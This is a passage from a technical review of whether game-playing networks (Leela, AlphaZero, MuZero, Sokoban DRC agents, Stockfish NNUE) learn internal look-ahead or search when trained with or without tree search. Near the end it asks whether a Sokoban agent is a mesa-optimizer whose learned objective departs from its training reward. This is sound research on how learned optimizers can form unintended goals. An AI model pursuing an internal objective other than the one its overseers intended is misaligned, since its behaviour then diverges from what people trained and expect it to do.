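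An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the search and adding many sharp positions to the training games. If the override comes from training mostly on ordinary positions, it should shrink as the network learns from the added ones. If it occurs because the search can handle tactics without the network, it should persist, since the search would handle the added positions too.

Researchers could also train two networks of the same design on the same positions, one to predict the search's visits and the other to predict the results of the games. They could then compare the number of forgotten puzzles in each at equal playing strength. More forgotten puzzles in the first network would point to suppression. The count should include only puzzles where the second-to-last layer ranks the correct move first and no longer does so when the look-ahead entries are cut. This would exclude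 puzzles where an early layer ranked the correct move first by luck.

The tools already work on a network that plays without search. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, applied the logit lens and removed attention heads one at a time in Maia-3, which imitates human players at a rating given as input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2,500 moved the computation behind knight forks almost one layer deeper in the eight-layer network. Researchers could use the same readings to count forgotten puzzles in Maia-3. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so its training positions and targets both differ from Leela's, and either could explain a difference between the two counts.

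## How strong the networks are with search switched off

The forgotten puzzles are several thousand positions that researchers chose for their tactics. To find out how much strength a network loses overall, researchers have it play whole games with and without search and compare the ratings.

### AlphaZero and Leela in one tournament

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. AlphaZero and Leela each entered in three versions. One played the policy head's top move, one used only the value head, and one ran a tree search of 400 simulations per move. The researchers also tested every version on the same 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

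| | Policy head alone | Value head alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: rating | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero: puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela: rating | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela: puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's raw policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98 per cent against its raw policy, and Leela with search would score about 96 per cent against its own. Still, Leela's network, using one pass and no search, would score about 26 per cent against AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

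Leela's entry was a network called T82. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but its name and size match the ones Miłosz and colleagues give for the 15-layer transformer in Sandmann and colleagues' experiments. So 2,292 is probably the strength, without search, of the same network in which researchers found look-ahead.

The size of these gaps depends on the opponents. When Ruoss and colleagues entered Leela on Lichess against other bots, the raw policy reached 2,224 and the version with search 2,620, a gap of 396 points instead of 566. Ratings also changed between versions of the tournament. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) quotes 1,620 for AlphaZero's raw policy from an earlier version, 157 points below the later figure. In chess, a few hundred simulations therefore add several hundred points, but a more exact figure would apply only to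 one set of opponents.

### A search one move deep

The value head can't choose a move directly, because it only evaluates positions. The program therefore tries every legal move on a copy of the board, runs the network on each resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Monroe and Chalmers describe this as "emulating a search of depth 1", which is more accurate than Ruoss and colleagues' description of it as playing without search. Hand-written code generates the positions and the network evaluates them, as in any external search.

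Even this tiny search cuts the share of unsolved puzzles by more than half, from 44 to 18 per cent for AlphaZero and from 11 to 4 per cent for Leela. Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest that trying a move helps because it does the first step of the look-ahead for the network. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head mostly didn't rate the starting position as winning, but it did rate the position after the right move as winning.

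The benefit is smaller in whole games. The one-move search adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, less than a third of what 400 simulations add.

Ruoss and colleagues mainly studied a transformer with 270 million weights, which falls somewhere between the two methods. They trained it on positions from 10 million human games. For every legal move in each position, the chess program Stockfish 16 had estimated the chance of winning. The transformer takes a position and one move as input and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To choose a move, the transformer is run once for each legal move, and the move with the highest prediction is played.

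The code lists the candidate moves but doesn't play them, so the transformer has to infer how each one changes the board. But it gets a separate forward pass for each candidate, about 30 in a typical position, whereas a policy head has to rank them all in a single pass. The transformer's tournament rating of 2,299 therefore doesn't measure how well it plays with a single pass, although people often cite it as the standard example of chess without search.

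Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's best move in one pass. These networks solved 66 per cent of a smaller puzzle set, while networks of the same size that scored each move separately solved 83 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since scoring every move yields almost 30 times as many examples as predicting only the best one.

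### Why the same transformer has ratings of 2,299 and 2,895

In blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Leela with search had a lower rating, 2,858, but finished 559 points above the transformer in the tournament.

To put the tournament on a familiar scale, Ruoss and colleagues set the transformer's rating in it equal to the 2,299 it had earned against other bots on Lichess. What needs explaining is why the transformer did so much better against people on Lichess than against bots, and they suggest three possible reasons:

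- People tend to resign lost positions. Bots play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to finish a won game.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may have drifted apart.
- The transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

They did not test which of these matters most. The transformer also had help from Stockfish in winning positions. It receives only the current position, so when it had several easy wins it could switch between plans and never complete one. To prevent this, the program let Stockfish choose among the transformer's five best moves when the transformer estimated that each had a chance of winning above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed it.

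Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has rated one at the slow time controls at which human players earn that title. They found only five other games against a person, which Lin and colleagues report. Leela's BT4 network, playing from its policy alone, won all five against someone rated above 2,100. A player only 200 points stronger than their opponent would win all five about a quarter of the time, assuming no draws.

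### Newer networks and longer searches

Monroe and colleagues ran a similar tournament with the transformer design that Leela now uses, again fixing the 270-million-weight transformer's rating at 2,299. Their largest network, Leela-CF, has 191 million weights. Using its policy head alone, it reached a rating of 2,374 and solved 93.5 per cent of the puzzles. With the one-move search, it reached 2,466 and solved 97.2 per cent, but needed about 20 times as much computation.

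Leela-CF plays better with one pass than the older transformer does with a pass for every legal move. A convolutional Leela network of almost the same size reached a rating of only 2,096 by policy, and Leela-CF would be expected to score about 83 per cent against it. When Monroe and colleagues put the two networks inside the full engine, with search, Leela-CF was still more than 100 points better. That advantage looks smaller, but frequent draws between strong engines compress the rating scale, so it's hard to say how much search narrowed the gap.

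Leela-CF learned from stored games in which a smaller Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that networks trained on such games were about equally strong whether the search used a convolutional network or a transformer. They conclude that the strength of the teacher, meaning the network and search together, is "far more important" than the kind of network it uses.

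This fits how training works, because the policy head learns only from the search's visit counts, not from how the search produced them. But the experiment they describe varied the kind of network, and they report no figures for stronger and weaker searches, so it is better evidence that the kind of network doesn't matter than that the strength of the search does.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured how one network's strength grows with search over a much wider range. The network has only 6.3 million weights and learned from self-play in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Braun rated it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move.

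| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred simulations add more than all the rest combined. Matches against a second Stockfish setting gave 2,328 instead of 2,456 for 100 simulations, so individual rows are uncertain, but both sets show the gains shrinking as simulations are added.

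The gap of 1,593 points overstates what the policy head failed to learn from the search that trained it. That search ran only 300 to 600 simulations per move, so the policy targets could not include anything that only a longer search would find. In a separate test, a search of 600 simulations chose the same move as one of 10,000 in 72 per cent of positions. A fairer comparison is with a search of the size used in training, which would fall between 2,456 and 2,925 points in the table. That leaves a gap of roughly 800 to 1,250 points.

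### Go and Hex

In Go, the gap is larger. Silver and colleagues gave the full AlphaGo Zero program an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and its network alone 3,055 when it played its most probable move. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the estimate depends on a chain of results against programs of intermediate strength.

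One of those programs, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. It ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, would score about 37 per cent against it.

These results don't show that Go networks learn less from search than chess networks do. Five seconds is enough for about 20,000 simulations at the speed Silver and colleagues report for a smaller network, or 50 times as many as AlphaZero had in the chess tournament. Go games also almost never end in draws, which makes rating differences larger.

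Jones (2021) estimated that AlphaZero-style programs playing Hex could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation in search if they had ten times as much in training. At that rate, a program that needs 225 units of search to reach some level would need 15 with ten times the training, and only one with a hundred times the training. The trade stops when the search is down to a single position.

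Training still takes far more compute than search in absolute terms. Jones attributes this to search only having to improve the move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions the program might meet. Hubinger and colleagues assume the same in their model. Jones cautions that such a smooth trade between training and search may be specific to Hex.

The exchange rate shows that training and search can substitute for each other in producing strong play. The strength gained from extra training could come from better judgement of positions, a larger stock of patterns or deeper look-ahead, and the exchange rate doesn't show which.

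### Good at puzzles, weaker at chess

Most of the evidence for learned look-ahead comes from puzzles, but higher puzzle scores often don't go with greater playing strength. The 270-million-weight transformer solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles and Leela's raw policy solved 88.6 per cent, yet their tournament ratings were only seven points apart. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 per cent and was rated 171 points higher than the transformer.

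Monroe and Chalmers found an even clearer mismatch between rating and puzzle-solving among small networks. Their 6-million-weight network was rated 98 points higher than Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-weight transformer, which scores each move separately. But it solved only 65 per cent of the puzzles in one pass, while the transformer solved 86 per cent.

Miłosz and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They trained Leela-CF further on puzzle solutions and tested it on puzzles it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its rating fell by 258 points. It won 169 and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. They think this happened because they trained the network on a fixed set of outside positions instead of those it reaches in its own games. In an ordinary game there is usually no winning tactic, and a network that plays as though there were one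 will often damage its position.

Playing strength is therefore a poor measure of look-ahead. If one network was trained with search and another without it, the one with the lower rating might still look further ahead.

### What the gap can show

A strong raw policy shows that the network has absorbed much of what the search produces, but its rating doesn't show how, or whether the network looks ahead. Leela's policy head and the 270-million-weight transformer have nearly equal ratings, though they choose moves in different ways, and Leela's policy head learned from the visit counts of its own kind of search while the transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

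Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers, which might bear on whether the networks look ahead, because a network that calculates step by step would benefit from having more of them. With the number of weights held constant, accuracy on puzzles was 55 per cent with 2 layers, 80 per cent with 8, 81 per cent with 16 and 80 per cent with 32. A network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, so the measurements are noisy. Depth evidently helps up to a point, but patterns built out of simpler patterns also need several layers, so a network without any look-ahead could show the same trend.

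The remaining gap, which measures what one pass fails to reproduce, is just as hard to interpret. The built-in search may not be the cause, because networks that never had a search to rely on show large gaps as well. The 270-million-weight transformer always plays without a tree search, and it finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a policy network for 13-by-13 Hex learned from the results of games without tree search. With a search added afterwards, it beat the unaided network in 81 to 99.6 per cent of games.

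The gap also depends on things unrelated to suppression. Leela's raw policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, and the main reasons probably include a larger network and years of refinement to its design and training. A longer search widens the gap without changing the network.

Two of the newer results bear indirectly on suppression. If external search made up for what a network lacked, giving a strong and a weak network more search should bring their ratings closer together. Braun compared a network with a smaller one trained to copy its outputs. The copy was 176 points weaker with 25 simulations each and 258 points weaker with 250 each. In a later comparison of a different pair, the gap was 417 points at 10,000 simulations and 378 at 100,000, a change well within the margin of error. In these matches, search mostly added to the networks' abilities without narrowing the gap between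 them, which is closer to the version of the extended model in which learned and external search add up. But the networks may have differed mainly in how well they judged positions, and more search might still narrow a difference in look-ahead.

In the second result, Miłosz and colleagues tried to make Leela-CF play better on its own by having it play itself without search and training it on the results. This training might have recovered lost strength if learning from search had left the network with look-ahead it wasn't using, or with habits that only make sense when a search corrects them. The largest gain from any version was about 17 points. The network did get somewhat better at tactics, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77 to 81 per cent.

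A gain of 17 points is tiny compared with the hundreds that search adds, so the network probably didn't have much unused strength that a little training could bring out. But the training lasted only 2,000 steps, and it mainly promoted moves the network already ranked second or third. In the 390 positions where the original network gave the solution a probability below 5 per cent, neither of the two trained versions analysed learned to play it. And because search had already shaped the network before this training, the experiment can't show what the same network would have learned without search from the start.

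## What happens when search is left out of training

Several groups have come close to comparing networks trained with and without search. Some removed search from a system that normally uses it, but measured only scores. Others trained agents without search and looked for planning inside them, but had no search-trained network to compare them with.

### MuZero with less search

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran three tests of this kind in Atari games. In the simplest, they varied the amount of search that fully trained MuZero networks used to play. The networks had trained with 50 simulations per move. Their average score across 57 games rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at about 100. The networks also played well with a single simulation, which means following the raw policy. But this test removes search only after training, so it can't show what the networks would have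 learned without it.

The second test used a version trained on Ms. Pacman without search. The size of the network and the amount of training stayed the same. A single output head, which estimates the future reward from each action, replaced the policy and value heads. The network learned by Q-learning, the method behind the DQN. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the reward still to come.

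The version trained without search learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score, about the same as that of R2D2, the strongest earlier Q-learning agent. As a rough guide to the gap, R2D2 scored about 42,000 points on Ms. Pacman in the paper's main results, and MuZero scored about 243,000.

However, this test removed search and also changed the training targets and output heads. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that search provides a better learning signal than Q-learning, whose targets are noisy and biased. If so, the search-free network did worse because its learning signal was worse, regardless of where the planning was happening. They didn't examine either network for look-ahead.

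The third test varied the amount of search during training. Networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster and reached higher scores. Six simulations per move were enough to learn an effective policy, even though the search could not try each of Ms. Pacman's eight possible actions once. This comes close to a direct test of the 2019 prediction, which would change only the strength of the search. But all the networks used 50 simulations per move when tested, so their scores reflect both what the networks had learned and what the search added.

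### Separating the uses of search

MuZero uses search to produce the policy targets, to choose moves in the training games and to choose moves when the finished program plays. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched each of these uses on and off separately. They tested eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three tasks controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 per cent and the full MuZero gets 100.

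| Search used for policy targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move deep | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One move deep | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

In the first four rows, the raw policy plays the test without search, so these rows show how search during training affects the network itself. Better targets and better training games helped by similar amounts, and together they nearly doubled the score. Using search in the test added only about ten points and made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum.

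Networks trained with more search played better when they later had to play without it, which suggests that they hadn't come to rely on it. This doesn't settle whether they learned to look ahead, because the extra strength could have come from better pattern recognition. The weakest version also still used some search in training, since it looked one step ahead with the learned model to compute its targets.

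Hamrick and colleagues also found that when they limited search to two moves ahead, the raw policy still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. They warn that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. If good habits are enough to solve a task, removing search from training might have little effect on look-ahead, because the network would have learned little of it anyway.

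One result shows a network depending on its search. When researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action in turn, performance collapsed, even when the search used the real rules of the game. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the raw policy, although the same kind of one-move search improves on the raw policy in chess.

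Hamrick and colleagues think the value head makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely chooses. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids those actions, so the errors do little harm in that search. Training with a particular search can therefore leave weaknesses that only that search hides. Here the network was weak at judging unusual positions, and the experiment doesn't show whether training with search leaves a similar weakness in the network's own ability to look ahead.

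### Sokoban agents that never had a search

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become impossible to solve. This makes Sokoban a popular test of planning.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent to play Sokoban with no search and no model of the rules. Its network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It also carries its memory from one action to the next, whereas Leela's network starts afresh in every position. The agent learned by trial and error. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

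After a billion steps in Sokoban, DRC, a general-purpose network, solved 99 per cent of the test levels. Networks with built-in planning did worse. One that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84 per cent, and ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN with built-in tree search, solved 57 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a DQN might learn something like TreeQN's algorithm by itself. The method DRC learned worked far better than ATreeC's built-in search.

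Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour, and one of their tests is whether an agent performs better with extra time to compute. They made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more passes through the network while the position stayed the same. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory didn't improve.

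In a later study of the same kind of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With further training, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent had learned to solve more of those without the extra time.

External search was still useful even after networks learned to plan internally. On the hardest set of levels, a larger DRC network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC network solved 94 per cent, but took 10 hours.

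### Reading and changing the agent's plan

If extra thinking time helps an agent, that suggests it is planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might also improve with more passes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC agent.

Every square has two labels. One is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later in the level, so they can't be determined from the board alone.

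A probe with only 160 weights predicted the agent's later moves from the 32 activations at a single square, and did far better than a probe given the board instead. The predictions for neighbouring squares usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate as the network made more passes, so the plan was improving before the agent moved.

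Next, Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route, which it normally takes, or a long one. Using the patterns of activations that the probe had learned for each label, they added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Adding random patterns of the same size worked about 30 per cent of the time.

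In another 200 levels, researchers tried to change the route along which the agent pushed a box. They succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent when they used random patterns.

The Sokoban experiments go further than the patching experiments on Leela. In Leela, damaging the activations at the square of a later move made the correct first move less likely. In Sokoban, the researchers could replace the agent's plan with a different one, which the agent then carried out over many steps.

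The researchers also saved copies of the network throughout the first 50 million steps of training. The better a copy represented the two labels, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given extra time to compute before acting. They report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that uses a ResNet, a feedforward network without DRC's memory, so planning in Sokoban may not require a network with loops.

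### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a DRC network. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which store parts of a planned route. In a "right" path channel for boxes, a high number at a square means a box on that square will be pushed right.

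Suppose that a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network builds the route roughly as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to the box and next to the target, in the channels for the directions that could connect them.
2. Small sets of weights, the plan-extension kernels, extend these activations one square at a time. Some work forwards from the box and others backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn a corner when it can't continue straight.
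3. Obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The same kernels spread these back along the route and erase the steps that led to the obstacle, so that another route can replace it.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each direction's channel suppresses the other. The stronger one soon wins.

The plan-extension kernels encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in a given direction. This is in effect part of the rules of Sokoban, which nobody gave to the network.

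In one of several tests of this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. They did this at every step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

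To test the fourth step, they built a level with two equally good routes for a box: down then right, or right then down. Normally, one route suppressed the other within a few passes. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used this explanation to improve the agent. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying its plan-extension kernels by 1.4 let it sustain longer routes and solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights had the same main components.

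### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

The network generates alternative routes, compares their activations and follows the route with the stronger activation. This is learned search, which nobody has yet shown in Leela's network. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their agent a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to represent an objective internally. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels meet this requirement because their activations work like a score. Targets raise the activation of routes that lead to them, and obstacles lower it.

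This score doesn't quite match the reward the agent trained on. Training deducted a small amount for every step, but the activations don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route tend to meet first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. This is a harmless example of the concern, raised in the 2019 paper, that training may select an objective other than the intended one.

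The agent fits the definition better than a network that follows only one line of play. One could object that the preference for whichever route connects first is part of the procedure, and that the network has no separate objective for evaluating finished plans. The definition doesn't specify how separate the objective has to be.

An agent with no external search learned to search, while researchers have found only look-ahead in a network trained on search results. This fits the 2019 prediction, but the two systems differ in many other ways. In Sokoban, pushing a box affects only neighbouring squares, so one small set of weights can represent that rule everywhere on the board. The agent also has no opponent whose replies it must consider. DRC can refine a plan over many steps, while Leela's network has to choose a move in a single pass of 15 layers. Any of these differences could explain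 why the Sokoban agent learned to search, and some also make search easier for researchers to find.

### Retraining Leela's network without search

When Miłosz and colleagues had Leela-CF play itself without search, the learning signal for a move was

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where s is the position before the move, s′ is the position after it and v is the value head's estimate of the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player whose turn it is. Suppose that White's expected score is 0.55 and that, after White's move, Black's is 0.35. White's has risen to 0.65, so A is 0.10 and training makes the move more likely. No search compares the move with alternatives.

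Playing strength hardly changed, but the network got better at tactics. With the two main changes to the training method combined, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 puzzles and from 60.0 to 62.7 per cent on especially difficult puzzles. Accuracy on short mates was already close to 100 per cent, so most of the improvement in finding mates was on longer ones, such as mates in four. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides, and Cruz found that an older Leela network looked about that far ahead.

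Better results on long mates could mean that the network had learned to look further ahead. Miłosz and colleagues suggest instead that it had stopped overriding winning moves it had already found. This would fit Sandmann and colleagues' work on forgotten puzzles. In 71 per cent of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the solution was its second choice, so a small change was often enough to correct the mistake.

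Reading the network's preferences layer by layer, before and after retraining, could help distinguish between these explanations. If the network had stopped overriding its own solutions, its preferences should change mainly in the last layers. If it had learned to look further ahead, the middle layers should contain more information about later moves. Miłosz and colleagues measured the network's outputs and did not run these tests.

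Search had already shaped the network, and it still influenced the new training because the value head that supplied the learning signal had learned from games played with search. The most successful versions penalized the policy for moving far from the original. Without a penalty, the network's play narrowed until a single sequence of opening moves had a probability of 99.9 per cent. Its typical chance of playing out an entire mate in five fell from about 16 per cent to 1 per cent.

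### The missing experiment

A limited literature review found no study that trained matched networks with and without search and then measured look-ahead in both. Chung, Niekum and Krueger came close in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They compared two kinds of planning agent (DRC agents and those that plan with an explicit model, including MuZero) with agents that don't plan. They expected future actions to be easier to predict from the computations of the planning agents. According to Bush and colleagues, they also found that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban. But MuZero and DRC differ in network design as well as in their use of search, so a difference between them can't be attributed to search alone.

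Sokoban would suit the matched experiment because an agent can learn to play it well without search, and researchers already know how to find the agent's plans. They could train one DRC network by trial and error, as before, and an identical one to predict the visit counts of a tree search that uses the game's rules. Guez and colleagues have already trained DRC networks to imitate an expert, but they compared only how accurately networks of different sizes predicted the expert's actions.

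Adding two more networks would separate the uses of search, as Hamrick and colleagues did. One network would choose its own actions in training and learn from targets supplied by search. The other would learn only from rewards, while search chose the actions. The second network would need a correction for this, because otherwise training would reward it for copying the search's successful choices, and it would still be learning from search.

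The researchers would then run Bush and colleagues' probes and steering tests on all four networks, and measure how much each improves with extra thinking time. They would need to train each network several times from different random weights, because the results can vary. If learning from search discourages internal planning, the networks with search targets should have weaker plans than networks that solve as many levels without them, and if it encourages planning, their plans should be stronger.

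A chess version would be harder but would bear more directly on AlphaZero. Researchers could use Leela's design for all the networks and run the tests developed by Jenner and colleagues, with a few precautions:

- **Puzzles.** All the networks should solve the puzzles used for the main comparison, and the altered positions should mislead all of them. The researchers should also report results on each network's own solved puzzles, because a network that looks further ahead may solve some that the others miss.
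- **Confidence.** The usual measure, the drop in log odds, depends on how sharply a network prefers its favourite move. Training without search can change this a great deal. In Miłosz and colleagues' experiment, the policy's average entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, fell from 1.69 to 0.22 without a penalty. A fairer measure would be the share of the total effect that comes from the future move's square. Suppose that patching this square lowers the log odds by 2 in two networks, but the altered position as a whole lowers them by 4 in one and by 8 in the other. The square then accounts for half of the effect in the first network and only a quarter in the second.
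- **Attention heads.** The head that links the 3rd move to the 1st will probably be in a different place in each network. The researchers would have to find it separately each time, using different puzzles from the ones in the final test.
- **Training effort.** A search of 800 simulations calls the network about 800 times for each move. With the same computing power, a network without search could play several hundred times as many games. The researchers should therefore compare the networks after equal numbers of games, after equal amounts of computation and at equal playing strength. The answers might differ.

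The main risk is that a chess network trained without search never becomes strong enough for a useful comparison. Braun's small network took only 2.5 days to train on one machine, so researchers could try several ways of training without search at that scale before paying for a larger run.

Even this experiment would not fully test the argument in the 2019 paper. AlphaZero's policy loss gives the network no credit for what the search does, so comparing networks trained on visit counts and on rewards would mostly measure the effect of learning from search results. Researchers would also need a network of the same design whose training scores the move chosen by the network and search together, because that is where built-in search should make learned look-ahead unnecessary, if it ever does.

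## When outside search does replace look-ahead inside the network

Stockfish fits the 2019 paper's description of hard-coded search better than AlphaZero does, because its network supplies only the objective. The network has no policy head. It takes a position and outputs a single number that estimates how well the player to move is doing, and an alpha-beta search chooses the move.

### A network that runs millions of times a second

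Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-written formula until 2020, when version 12 switched mainly to a neural network. Yu Nasu introduced the network's design, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), for shogi programs in 2018. Sandmann and colleagues explain that NNUE runs fast enough on an ordinary processor to evaluate every position in the search, while Leela's much larger network needs a graphics processor and evaluates far fewer positions.

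The network is fast because of how it takes in a position. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the first version, which has 41,024 inputs for each player. Each input is either on or off, and nearly all of them stand for one combination of that player's king and another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f3". At most 30 are on at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers for each player, and three small layers with about 17,500 weights turn those numbers into an evaluation.

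An ordinary move switches one input off and another on. The program therefore keeps the 256 numbers from the previous position, subtracts the weights of the old input and adds those of the new one. This takes about a thousand additions and subtractions for both players together. The program recomputes a player's numbers from scratch only when that player's king moves.

The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, but each evaluation uses very few of them. Evaluating a position is close to looking up values learned in training and adding them together. Later versions also have a large first layer followed by much smaller ones. In one version, the first layer produces 3,072 numbers instead of 256, but the next two layers have sizes of only 15 and 32, according to Stockfish's source file *nnue architecture*. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions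 a second.

A rough calculation shows how much a slower network would reduce search depth. With 30 legal moves a turn and alpha-beta pruning at its best, each extra move of depth multiplies the work by about 5.5, the square root of 30. A network that took 30 times as long to run would make the search two moves shallower, so it would have to look about two moves further ahead by itself to compensate. Stockfish prunes more aggressively. If each extra move of depth only doubled the work, the same slowdown would make the search about five moves shallower.

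A slower evaluation can still be worthwhile if it is more accurate. According to Stockfish documentation reproduced in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, NNUE roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per second, yet the old formula was about 250 Elo points weaker by the time the developers removed it. Leela gives up far more speed and is still one of the strongest programs. So a time limit favours fast evaluation, but a large network can still be a viable choice.

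### Training on quiet positions

A fast evaluation can leave captures and checks to the search. When alpha-beta programs reach their depth limit, they usually continue with a quiescence search, which follows captures and similar moves until the position is quiet. The network's estimate matters most in these quiet positions, so developers concentrate its training on them.

Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, give precise rules for doing this in Chinese chess. They keep a position only if it meets three conditions:

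- The player to move is not in check.
- The evaluation without search differs from the result of a quiescence search by at most 60 hundredths of a pawn.
- The evaluation without search differs from the result of an ordinary minimax search by at most 70 hundredths of a pawn.

In chess, these rules would remove the knight sacrifice from the training data. In the position before the sacrifice, a search three moves deep finds checkmate, so its result differs greatly from the evaluation without search. After the knight lands on g6, Black is in check and can win a knight. The filter discards the positions in which look-ahead would help the network most.

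The simpler filter in *nnue-pytorch*, a version of Stockfish's training code, skips positions where the king is in check or the best move is a capture. Some tactical positions still get through. The filter would remove the position after the sacrifice but keep the one before it, where White is not in check and the winning move captures nothing.

Tan and Watkinson Medina report that including unstable positions "drastically ruins" training. The error stays high, and the resulting program may sacrifice pieces for no reason. This suggests that their 0.6-megabyte network was too small to learn tactics, even when trained on positions that required them. But they give no figures for a network trained with those positions included. Their finished network won 65 per cent of games against a hand-written evaluation. This shows that the method works as a whole, but not how much the filtering of unstable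 positions contributed.

Filtering doesn't keep search results out of training. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the original training targets as evaluations from searches of moderate depth, and *nnue-pytorch* reports the best results with 16 billion positions searched to depth 9. Because the network is trained on search results, each evaluation it gives at the end of a search approximates the result of searching further, which is why *Chess AI* (2021) calls it a "search depth multiplier".

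Stockfish's network is therefore also distilled, though it learns only values, not visit counts. The network in the newest version, Stockfish 19, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. If that Leela network looks ahead like the one Jenner and colleagues studied, Stockfish's network is learning to match the results of look-ahead with far less computation.

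### The designers supply the pressure

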